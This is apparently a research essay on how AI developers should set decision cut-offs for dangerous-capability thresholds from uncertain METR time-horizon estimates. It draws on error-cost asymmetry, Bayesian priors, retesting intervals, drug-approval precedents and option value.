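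Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. The table's last column gives the lowest estimate at which the developer should treat a model as above the threshold.

| Interval, each way | Chance of being above, estimate of 8 hours | Chance of being above, estimate of 32 hours | Lowest estimate to act on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 2.5% | 97.5% | 10.0 hours |
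| Factor of 3 | 11% | 89% | 7.6 hours |
| Factor of 5 | 20% | 80% | 5.3 hours |
| Factor of 10 | 28% | 72% | 3.3 hours |

If the estimate is 8 hours and the interval is a factor of two, the chance that the model is above the threshold is 2.5%. That is less than the 9% cut-off, so the developer should treat the model as below the threshold. If the interval is a factor of five, the chance rises to 20%, and the developer should treat the model as above the threshold even though the estimate is the same. The decision changes at a factor of about 2.8.

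For a model with an estimate of 32 hours, a wider interval lowers the chance that the model is above the threshold, but never below 50%. The developer should treat this model as above the threshold however wide the interval is.

Width matters here only because one error is worse than the other. If both were equally bad, the cut-off would be 50%, and symmetrical error, however large, could not move the chance across it. If false alarms were the worse error, a wider interval could change the decision for the 32-hour estimate but not for the 8-hour one.

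METR's intervals for the strongest models are lopsided, so evaluators should use the width on the side facing the threshold. Claude Opus 4.6 has an estimated horizon of 12 hours, and the upper bound is 5.5 times that, which gives a 28% chance that the true horizon exceeds 20 hours. Using the lower side's factor of 2.3 in both directions would give only 12%.

### From a confidence interval to a probability

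These calculations treat the interval as a probability distribution over the true horizon, which a confidence interval is not. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2016), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, illustrate the difference with an absurd but valid procedure. A researcher draws two numbers from a population. If the first is larger, the interval contains every possible number, and otherwise it contains none. The interval contains the population's average half the time, which makes it a 50% confidence interval, but anyone who looks at it knows for certain whether it contains the average.

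Jerzy Neyman, who developed the theory of confidence intervals in the 1930s, intended them as a rule of behaviour that would limit how often people were wrong in the long run. He denied that a particular 95% interval had a 95% chance of containing the true value. The statistician Arthur Bowley objected in 1934 that researchers wanted that probability, and that they could get it only by first judging how likely the different values were.

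Such a judgment is called a prior. Bayes' theorem combines it with the test results by multiplying the prior probability of each possible horizon by the probability of getting those results if that horizon were the true one. The percentages in the table above are correct if the prior is flat, meaning that every doubling of the horizon is equally likely to contain the true value. In a comment on the article by Morey and colleagues, Perezgonzalez (2017) suggests that the two kinds of interval may not differ in practice when the prior is uninformative in this way.

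However, a flat prior poorly describes what evaluators know. It makes a new model as likely to have a horizon of one to two years as one of four to eight hours, even if the best model a month earlier had a horizon of five hours. Some people distrust other priors as subjective, but draft guidance on clinical trials from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats a prior as information from before the study, and *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026) defends this framing.

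### Earlier models as a prior

For time horizons, the obvious prior information is the trend across earlier models. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, horizons are fitted without using release dates, so the trend adds information that a model's own test results don't contain. An evaluator can fit the trend without the new model, extend it to that model's release date, and allow for both the scatter of individual models and the uncertainty in the growth rate.

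If the prediction and the measurement both have lognormal errors, the best combination is a weighted average of their logarithms, with each weight equal to one over the variance. Suppose a test gives 8 hours with an interval of a factor of five, and the trend's prediction is good to within a factor of three:

| Trend's prediction | Combined estimate | Chance of being above 16 hours |
|---|---|---|
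| 4 hours | 5.0 hours | 0.6% |
| 8 hours | 8.0 hours | 7% |
| 16 hours | 12.8 hours | 32% |

The combined interval extends a factor of about 2.5 each way, narrower than the interval from either source alone. When the trend also predicts 8 hours, the chance that the model is above the threshold falls from 20% to 7%, and the developer can treat it as below. The trend alone would give 11%, so even this imprecise test affects the decision.

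Moss's *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* estimates the trend and the models' abilities together. It assumes that each model's ability deviates randomly from the trend, since models released on the same day aren't equally capable. An evaluator who uses a trend as a prior also has to choose among trend shapes that fit the past data equally well, although the choice should matter little for a model released soon after the last one.

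Claude Mythos Preview was an early test of such a prior. On April 7, 2026, before METR published its estimate, Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, predicted a horizon of about 16 hours from the relation between earlier models' general capability scores and their time horizons. METR estimated at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. The agreement is encouraging but weak evidence, because 16 hours was about the most METR's suite could measure.

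*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* argues that the model was far ahead of the trend and that its horizon probably exceeded 40 hours, because it completed two of three AI research tasks that would take an expert longer than that. Two successes on three tasks are compatible with success rates from 9% to 99%, so they don't establish a 40-hour horizon. But if the argument is right, a prior based on the trend would have pulled the estimate down for the kind of model that a safety policy most needs to catch.

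A change in the growth rate has the same effect. If horizons had been doubling every 131 days and the pace then doubled, as METR estimates Anthropic's overall progress roughly did, horizons would grow by a factor of 6.9 in six months, compared with 2.6 under the old trend. The prior would be too low by a factor of 2.6, which uses up most of the factor-of-three allowance in the example. An evaluator can reduce this risk by giving the prior a longer upper tail, so that a high test result counts for more when it conflicts with the trend.

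Any error that the models' horizons share also affects the trend. If the people METR timed were too slow as a group, both the prediction and the measurement would be too high, and combining them would make the wrong answer look more certain.

### Three working rules

Simpler rules don't require calculating a probability, but each implies a cut-off and therefore a ratio between the two costs. The table shows both for three common rules and for the ten-to-one costs in the example, assuming a flat prior and a threshold of 16 hours. The last two columns give the lowest estimate at which a developer would treat the model as above the threshold.

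| Rule | Implied cut-off | Implied cost of a miss, in false alarms | Interval of a factor of 2 | Interval of a factor of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the point estimate | 50% | 1 | 16.0 hours | 16.0 hours |
| Act when the upper end of the 95% interval reaches the threshold | 2.5% | 39 | 8.0 hours | 3.2 hours |
| Fix the miss rate at 5% | 5% | 19 | 8.9 hours | 4.1 hours |
| Ten-to-one costs | 9% | 10 | 10.0 hours | 5.3 hours |

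Acting on the point estimate ignores the interval's width. *Probabilistic Prediction for Binary Treatment Choice* (Manski, 2022) covers the medical version of this rule, in which a doctor acts as if the estimated probability of illness were the true one. Manski judges rules by their maximum regret, which is the largest amount by which a rule's expected loss can exceed that of the best possible decision.

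In the time-horizon example, the worst case for the point-estimate rule is a model just above 16 hours. Its estimate falls below 16 hours about half the time, so the regret is half a miss, or five false alarms. A developer can reduce the maximum regret to 0.9 false alarms, the lowest possible, by setting the cutoffs for action at exactly the estimates in the table's last row. The ten-to-one rule can therefore be justified without a prior, provided that the costs don't depend on how far a model is from the threshold.

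**Acting on the upper end** of the interval is close to what METR did in 2025, when it checked that even a high projection for OpenAI's models stayed below 20 hours. This rule is right if a miss is about 39 times as bad as a false alarm. The main objection is that it triggers for almost any strong model once the suite saturates, because the upper end then depends more on the shortage of hard tasks than on the model.

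METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 show how an upper-end rule can go wrong. With a 20-hour threshold, the rule would have raised an alarm on the first estimate and cancelled it a few weeks later, when the enlarged task suite lowered the upper end. A developer who weighted the two errors ten to one would not have raised the alarm, because the chance of exceeding 20 hours was only about 3%.

Setting the alarm cut-off by error costs alone doesn't solve the problem of saturation. With a flat prior, the chance of being above the threshold approaches 50% for every model as the interval widens, so any cut-off below 50% eventually triggers an alarm. A prior based on the trend prevents this for weak models. If the trend predicts one hour, to within a factor of three, an uninformative test leaves the chance of exceeding 16 hours close to zero. For a model that the trend puts near the threshold, an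 alarm after an uninformative test is reasonable, because neither the trend nor the test rules out that the model is above it.

**Fixing the miss rate in advance** follows Neyman and Egon Pearson's approach to testing hypotheses. They limited the probability of the more serious error, then looked for the test that made the other error as rare as possible. Here, evaluators start from the hypothesis that the model is above the threshold, and reject that hypothesis only if a model that capable would rarely score so low. With a limit of 2.5%, this gives the same decisions as acting on the upper end of a 95% interval.

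If the developer fixes the miss rate at 5%, less precise tests lead to more false alarms. For example, suppose a model's true horizon is 4 hours and the threshold is 16 hours. The developer would wrongly treat the model as above the threshold 1% of the time if the interval extends a factor of two each way, 20% of the time at a factor of three, and 48% at a factor of five. The rule guarantees few misses at any level of precision, but the 5% figure is arbitrary unless someone derives it from the costs of the two errors.

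### Setting error rates from costs in drug approval

Drug regulators also decide from uncertain tests, so they can approve a drug that doesn't work or reject one that does. By convention, a trial limits the chance of approving an ineffective drug to 2.5% and has about an 80% chance of detecting an effective one. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, object that these numbers came from other industries, particularly manufacturing, where rejecting a good product does much less harm than withholding a good drug from dying patients.

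They replace the convention with estimates of harm, on a scale from 0 for full health to 1 for death. Approving an ineffective drug does 0.07 of harm to each patient, an average for the harmful effects of medical treatment in the United States. The harm to each patient from rejecting an effective drug is the severity of the disease, which they calculate from deaths, disability and the number of cases. They add the harm from the trial itself, in which some participants take a useless drug and every extra participant delays an effective one. Assuming an even chance that the drug works, they choose the number of participants and the pass mark that minimise the total expected harm.

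| Disease | Severity | Cost of wrong rejection / cost of wrong approval | Implied decision cut-off | Best chance of approving an ineffective drug | Participants per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 10 | 9% | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis | 0.49 | 7 | 12% | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 0.7 | 58% | 1.2% | 2,414 |

The cut-off column follows from the severities, and the formula for the best pass mark reduces to Elkan's rule. For pancreatic cancer, the costs are about ten to one, as in the time-horizon example, so the regulator should approve a drug if its chance of working is more than about 9%. The 27.9%, by contrast, is the chance that a drug that doesn't work will pass. The published version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), puts that chance at 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to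 1.5% for prostate cancer.

Missing a dangerous capability is like rejecting an effective drug, and a false alarm is like approving an ineffective one. By the same reasoning, a developer that considers a miss ten times as bad as a false alarm should accept frequent false alarms for models near the threshold. With an interval of a factor of three, it would treat a model with a true horizon of 8 hours as above the 16-hour threshold 54% of the time, and one with a true horizon of 4 hours 13% of the time.

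The optimal error rate depends heavily on the prior. If the prior probability that a pancreatic cancer drug works is 60% instead of 50%, the optimal chance of approving an ineffective drug rises from 27.9% to 51.2%. The cut-off stays at 9% because it depends only on the costs of the two errors, but drugs can reach it with weaker trial results. A safety policy that fixes an error rate therefore implicitly assumes how many models are dangerous, while fixing a cut-off lets evaluators update that assumption.

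The precedent is less helpful for estimating how bad each error would be, because regulators have national statistics on death and disability for every major disease and nobody has comparable data on missed AI capabilities.

### When the cost ratio is a guess

A developer can often decide without knowing exactly how much more a miss costs than a false alarm. If the chance of being above the threshold is p, the two choices have equal expected costs when a miss costs (1 − p)/p times as much as a false alarm. For an estimate of 8 hours with an interval of a factor of five, this break-even ratio is 4, so people who think a miss is 10, 30 or 100 times as costly all reach the same decision. With an interval of a factor of two, the ratio is 39, and the person who thinks a miss is 100 times as costly disagrees with the other two.

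When the range of plausible ratios includes the break-even point, the developer should use the ordinary average of the ratios, because expected loss weights each possible loss by its probability. If a miss is equally likely to be 10 or 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the average is 55 and the cut-off is 1.8%. An 8-hour estimate with a factor-of-two interval would then call for safeguards.

An unlikely but extreme ratio can also dominate the average. A 1% chance that a miss is as bad as a million false alarms raises the average to at least 10,000 and lowers the cut-off to about 0.01%. Testing would then hardly ever clear a capable model. Anyone who sets a ratio has to decide how seriously to take such possibilities, and better tests of the model don't help with that decision.

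It also matters who sets the ratio, because a developer bears most of the loss from a false alarm, through delays and missed sales, while much of the harm from a miss would fall on other people. If the loss from a miss is ten times the loss from a false alarm, and the developer bears only a tenth of the loss from a miss, the developer's own ratio is one to one. Its cut-off is then 50%, so it would act on the point estimate. For drugs, Montazerhodjat and Lo suggest that a board of patients, doctors, companies and others estimate the losses from each error, while FDA officials keep the final decision so that no party can game the process. A similar division would be possible for AI if someone other than the developer set the ratio.

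### Incentives to measure well

Approval rules also affect what developers choose to test. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, give the example of a company that knows its drug doesn't work. A trial costs $10 million and has a 5% chance of getting the drug approved anyway. If approval is worth $100 million, the company expects to lose $5 million by running the trial, so it doesn't run it. If approval is worth $1 billion, it expects to gain $40 million. If companies tested 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, and effective drugs had an 80% chance of approval, 56% of approved drugs would be ineffective. Cutting the chance of wrongful approval to 0.5% would make testing an ineffective drug unprofitable even when approval is worth $1 billion.

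An AI developer that has to test every model may still be able to commission several evaluations and rely on the most favourable. Suppose its model is above the threshold and each evaluation has a 2.5% chance of missing this. Another evaluation with fresh tasks is worth paying for if avoiding the safeguards would save the developer more than 40 times the evaluation's price. A fixed miss rate therefore protects the public only if every evaluation counts towards the decision, including the unfavourable ones.

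Acting on the point estimate alone rewards poor measurement, because a dangerous model is more likely to score below the threshold when the interval is wide. If a model's true horizon is 32 hours, its estimate falls below a 16-hour threshold 2.5% of the time when the 95% interval extends a factor of two each way, and 20% of the time when it extends a factor of five. With five independent evaluations at the wider interval, there is a 67% chance that at least one estimate falls below the threshold.

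An upper-end rule gives developers of safer models a reason to measure more precisely. For a true horizon of 4 hours, narrowing the interval from a factor of five to a factor of two cuts the chance of a false alarm from 61% to 2.5%. The rule therefore encourages improvements such as adding long tasks, as METR did in January. But a developer can also report a narrower interval without improving the test, by treating the suite as fixed and counting only run-to-run variance, so the policy has to specify how evaluators calculate the interval. The incentive disappears if a developer finds the safeguards cheap enough to accept without a test.

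Developers usually know things about their models that evaluators don't. *Truthful and Admissible Principal–Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters* (2026) considers agreements in which a developer states, before an experiment, the effect size it expects, with rewards designed to encourage honest claims. A safety policy could similarly require a developer to record the time horizon it expects before outside testing begins. Evaluators could use the forecast as part of the prior, and would stop using a developer's forecasts in later decisions if they were repeatedly too low.

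## Retesting when the cost of a miss grows with time

The single-decision formula compares the cost of one miss with the cost of one false alarm. But developers test repeatedly, so an error lasts only until a later test corrects it, and its cost depends on how long they wait to retest.

Suppose a false alarm costs 0.1 for each month that unneeded safeguards stay in place, and a miss that lasts d months costs 2^(d/3.6) − 1. A miss then costs 1 if it lasts 3.6 months, 3 if it lasts 7.2 and 7 if it lasts 10.8. The 3.6 months is METR's recent doubling time for time horizons, used here only as an illustration. Harm might not grow at that rate, because a model with twice the time horizon might do far more than twice the harm, or hardly any more.

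If tests are T months apart and the next test always corrects the error, then

decision cut-off = 0.1T / (0.1T + 2^(T/3.6) − 1)

The last two columns of the table show the cut-off if the cost of a miss stops growing at 5 or at 2.

| Months between tests | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Cut-off | Cut-off, miss capped at 5 | Cut-off, miss capped at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
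| 6 | 0.6 | 2.2 | 22% | 22% | 23% |
| 12 | 1.2 | 9.1 | 12% | 19% | 38% |
| 24 | 2.4 | 101 | 2% | 32% | 55% |

In the earlier example, the model has an 8-hour estimate and a 20% chance of being above the 16-hour threshold. The developer can treat it as below the threshold if the next test is less than about seven months away, but it needs the stronger safeguards if the next test is a year away.

The cut-off falls only because the harm compounds. If a miss did the same harm every month, equal to the exponential curve's starting rate, the cut-off would be 34% however far apart the tests were. A cap on the harm eventually reverses the effect, because a false alarm keeps costing money after the harm from a miss has reached the cap. But the caps in the table hardly matter when tests are up to six months apart, so a developer that tests at least that often doesn't need to know where the harm would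 level off.

### When the next test can miss too

Suppose each test has only an 80% chance of correcting an existing error of either kind. The cut-off falls to 27% with tests two months apart and to 11% with tests six months apart. With annual tests, the model gives no usable cut-off, because each test leaves one miss in five uncorrected while the harm grows tenfold between tests, so the expected harm has no upper limit. The expected harm stays finite only if each test catches at least 32% of misses when tests are two months apart, 69% at six months and 90% at twelve. Real harm can't grow forever, so with annual tests the decision depends almost entirely on where the harm levels off.

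A developer should also require stronger evidence that a model is below the threshold the longer it stays in use. If the model was above the threshold all along, the cost of the same miss is 6.9 for the second six months, compared with 2.2 for the first, so the cut-off at the second test is 8% instead of 22%. Passing the first test lowers the probability that the model is above the threshold, but not by much if the test was weak.

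These figures assume that tests err independently. A developer that reruns a saturated suite every two months will probably repeat the same error each time. If it replaces the suite once a year, the effective interval between tests is a year.

### How late a test suite detects a crossing

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a theoretical model of this kind of delay. It has three main assumptions:

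- Evaluators can rank tests on a single scale by the severity of the danger each one detects.
- At each level of danger u, the tests have a sensitivity r(u), the rate at which they detect danger that is really there.
- Evaluators take the highest level of danger that any test detects as their estimate.

The estimate is a lower bound, because tests for dangers beyond the AI's true level always fail. The model therefore has no false positives. If the true level is y, the probability that the estimate is no higher than x is

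F(x) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), integrating from x to y

If sensitivity is constant at k, the estimate soon settles about 1/k below the true level. The chance of never detecting that a threshold y* has been crossed is the same exponential, integrated from y* to the top of the scale.

Bova and colleagues give examples on a danger scale from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5 and danger rising by one level per time step. One pair of examples compares two test suites, each with the same sensitivity at every level. The stronger suite detects that danger has crossed the threshold after an average of 0.5 steps. The weaker suite, which is a quarter as sensitive, takes an average of 1.5 steps and has a probability of just under 0.1 of missing the crossing altogether.

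They then let the sensitivity of both suites drop to 0.1 above level 6, as if the evaluators had run out of money for harder tests. The weaker suite now has a 0.4 chance of missing the crossing. When it detects the crossing, the average lag is 1.27 steps, which is shorter than before only because many late detections have become misses. An evaluator who tracked only the average lag would think the suite had improved.

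If harm doubled with each time step, the 40% of crossings that the weaker suite never detected would account for about 87% of the expected harm. Each would cause 31 units of harm by the top of the scale, compared with an average of 3.3 for the crossings the suite did detect.

The 0.4 is an illustration, not an estimate for any real suite. Bova and colleagues say that real evaluations do produce false positives and that a real suite's sensitivity is difficult to infer. They also leave an upper-bound estimator to future work, though evaluators need one to rule out a capability. The result about hard tests is still relevant to METR's saturated suite, because when a suite has few tasks beyond the threshold, a model can go well past it before any result shows this.

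### Keeping options open while evidence arrives

Retesting also gives an AI developer a reason to delay anything it can't undo. In economics, this argument goes back to *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and an article by Claude Henry from the same year. *Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) restates it for a planner who can develop a piece of wild land now, develop it later or preserve it. Development is permanent, and the planner will learn how valuable the wild land is before the later decision.

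A planner who develops now gets the same result whether or not new information arrives. A planner who waits can choose the better use once its value is known. Let P and D be the later benefits of preserved and developed land. The gain from being able to learn, called the option value, is

option value = E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D])

The option value can't be negative, because choosing after the facts are known is at least as good as choosing before. In an example about a wild Mexican relative of maize that might yield a perennial crop, the expected later benefits are $3.1 billion from development and $0.8 billion from preservation. Even so, the option value is $0.33 billion, and the planner should develop now only if the immediate gain exceeds that amount.

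Releasing a model's weights is similar, since nobody can recall every copy. Suppose release eventually brings a benefit of 1 if the model is below a threshold and a loss of 9 if it is above, and there is a 10% chance that it is above. Releasing it now has an expected value of 0.9 − 0.9, or zero. If a test in six months will show whether the model is above the threshold, waiting and then releasing it only if it is below has an expected value of 0.9. The developer should therefore release now only if six months of earlier use is worth more than 0.9.

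The argument can fail in several ways:

- **No learning.** If the next test will be as uninformative as the last, the option value is zero and waiting has only its cost.
- **Learning by doing.** Fisher and Hanemann assume that the planner learns just as much without developing the land. Developers learn a good deal about a model by letting people use it, so a complete halt might also stop the evidence. A small, reversible release preserves more of both.
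- **Irreversible caution.** The OECD points out that policy costs can be irreversible too, for example when a firm buys equipment that has only one use. A developer can't recover months lost to a false alarm, and a rival with weaker safeguards might take the lead in the meantime.
- **Choices of degree.** The proof covers all-or-nothing decisions with benefits in proportion to the amount developed. Without those conditions, the prospect of learning can sometimes justify a larger first step.

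Economists disagree about how often the last problem arises. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that earlier researchers had mistaken sufficient conditions for necessary ones. When they slightly changed the benefits in a published counterexample, the case for caution held again. They consider the real exceptions to be special cases that probably matter little in practice. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the effect holds if information becomes more valuable as flexibility increases, but fails when people are very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another.

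Learning by doing and irreversible caution seem to be the more serious objections for AI safeguards. They weaken the case for stopping all use of a model whenever its classification is uncertain, but there is still a case for delaying the release of its weights.

### What another test is worth

A developer can use the option value to see that information is worth waiting for, but not to decide how long to wait. Bernanke's (1980) rule in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* is that a firm should make a permanent investment only when the cost of deferring it exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting.

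Suppose a developer's next scheduled test is six months away, and it can commission an extra one now. The extra test gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether the model is above the threshold or below it. Costs are the same as in the retesting model, and the stronger safeguards stay on while the developer waits for the result.

| Chance of being above | Best choice without the extra test | Expected cost without it | Expected cost with an immediate result | Longest worthwhile wait |
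|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | treat as below | 0.11 | 0.11 | none |
| 10% | treat as below | 0.22 | 0.15 | about 1 month |
| 20% | treat as below | 0.43 | 0.18 | about 5 months |
| 40% | treat as above | 0.36 | 0.25 | no limit |
| 60% | treat as above | 0.24 | 0.24 | no value in testing |

If the probability starts at 5%, the extra test can't change the developer's decision, because even a positive result would raise the probability only to 17%, which is below the 22% cut-off. If it starts at 60%, a negative result would still leave it at 27%, so the safeguards would stay on. An extra test of this quality can change the decision only if the probability starts between about 6% and 52%.

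At 10%, a delay of more than about a month does more harm than the information is worth. METR's two-week evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would have been quick enough, but building new tasks first would have taken too long. At 40%, the safeguards would be on anyway, so the developer loses nothing by waiting for the result.

### Four ways to buy certainty

**More runs** are the quickest evidence to get, but they soon stop helping. Beyond six runs per task, the one-third agent's error shrinks very little. If a time horizon's interval narrowed just as little, the chance that an agent with an 8-hour estimate has a true horizon above 16 hours would fall only from 20% to 19%. Extra runs are most useful when evaluators have run each task only once, or when they need to know whether an agent succeeds consistently.

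Adding long tasks narrows the interval much more. Quadrupling the number of independent tasks would halve the interval's width on a logarithmic scale, and if the estimate stayed at 8 hours, the chance of exceeding the threshold would fall from 20% to 5%. But evaluators need to build the tasks before the model arrives. Bova and colleagues find that evaluators who start late must build more tests in less time and know less about how quickly the danger is rising. They recommend splitting a fixed budget between tests near the current level of ability and tests for more severe dangers. Without the tests for severe dangers, estimates fall further and further behind, and without the tests near current ability, nobody can see a model approaching the threshold.

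A paired comparison with an earlier model reuses the existing tasks. If the errors in the two models' horizons have a correlation of 0.8, and each horizon is known to within a factor of five, their ratio is known to within a factor of about 2.8. Suppose other evidence, such as a year of closely monitored use, shows that the earlier model was at least a factor of four below the threshold. The new model could then measure up to 1.4 times as capable as the earlier one, and the upper end of its interval would still be below the threshold.

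Testing in stages requires fewer tasks when the answer is clear. Suppose a model at the threshold would solve half of a set of long tasks, and a safe model would solve a quarter. Evaluators run the tasks one at a time in random order. Each success doubles the odds that the model is at the threshold, and each failure reduces them by a third. Evaluators use a method that the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s to decide when to stop. Stopping when the odds have shifted by a factor of 19 in either direction limits each type of error to about 5%. They could conclude that the model is at the threshold after five successes in a row, or that it is safe after eight failures in a row.

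The staged test takes about 20 tasks on average, whereas a fixed-size test with the same error rates takes about 38. METR had 31 tasks of eight hours or more in January, which would have been too few for the fixed-size test but usually enough for the staged one. Tasks from the same family would provide less evidence than the rule assumes. When a miss is worse than a false alarm, evaluators should also require a larger shift to clear a model than to raise an alarm.

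Evaluators have to fix the stopping rule in advance. A developer that checked an ordinary 95% interval after every task and stopped as soon as the interval fell below the threshold would clear dangerous models far too often.

When a decision about a model is already pending, a staged test on the existing long tasks is usually the best choice, with a paired comparison if an earlier model has a good safety record. Developing new long tasks makes more sense for later models.

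### Doubts about the asymmetry

The low cut-offs rest on the assumption that the harm from a miss keeps compounding. Cotra notes that if AI's acceleration of research compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. An annual test could then come too late, whatever cut-off the developer chose.

A shortage of computing power might stop the growth well before that. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the feedback loop into three steps: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. The second step could fail if researchers have plenty of ideas but too few computers to test them. Progress at Anthropic became roughly twice as fast without hitting this compute bottleneck, which Davidson thinks rules out the strongest version of the bottleneck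 view. Mowshowitz likewise reports that METR observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns. Davidson still considers a later bottleneck plausible, and thinks some algorithms may work only at larger scales of training. Even without runaway growth, Davidson expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast.

The caps in the retesting model represent this possibility, and they hardly change the results for a developer that tests often. Slower growth would change the cut-offs at every testing interval. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolated time horizons with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap would not affect the growth rate, but Naam finds that the gap is widening. From June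 to October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations did. Naam used little data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration. If harm doubled every seven months instead of every 3.6, the cut-offs would be 48% with tests two months apart, 43% at six months and 34% at twelve. For a developer that tests often, the two kinds of error would then be almost equally bad, and acting on the point estimate would be nearly right.

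The cost of a false alarm may compound too. A developer that restricts its best model also restricts the safety researchers who use it, and discoveries they would have made may arrive too late for the next model. If the cost of a false alarm grew at the same rate as the cost of a miss, starting from 0.1 a month, the cut-off would stay at 34% for any interval. Developers can avoid some of this delay by exempting safety research from the restrictions.

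Repeated false alarms can also make people ignore a real one. Bova and colleagues list this among the barriers to effective testing. Under a tight deadline, they say, staff may dismiss an early warning as a false positive and then look for reasons to justify doing so. If each consecutive false alarm were twice as bad as the one before, the cut-off with six-monthly tests would rise from 22% for the first alarm to 36% for the second and 52% for the third.

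However, many false alarms are only early. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a model at half the threshold should have a successor that reaches it 3.6 months later, and the developer will need the safeguards then anyway. If the same security protects both models, at most 3.6 months of it is wasted, at a cost of 0.36. With annual tests, that would lower the cut-off from 12% to 4%. This reasoning doesn't apply to a postponed release, because the developer can't recover the lost time.
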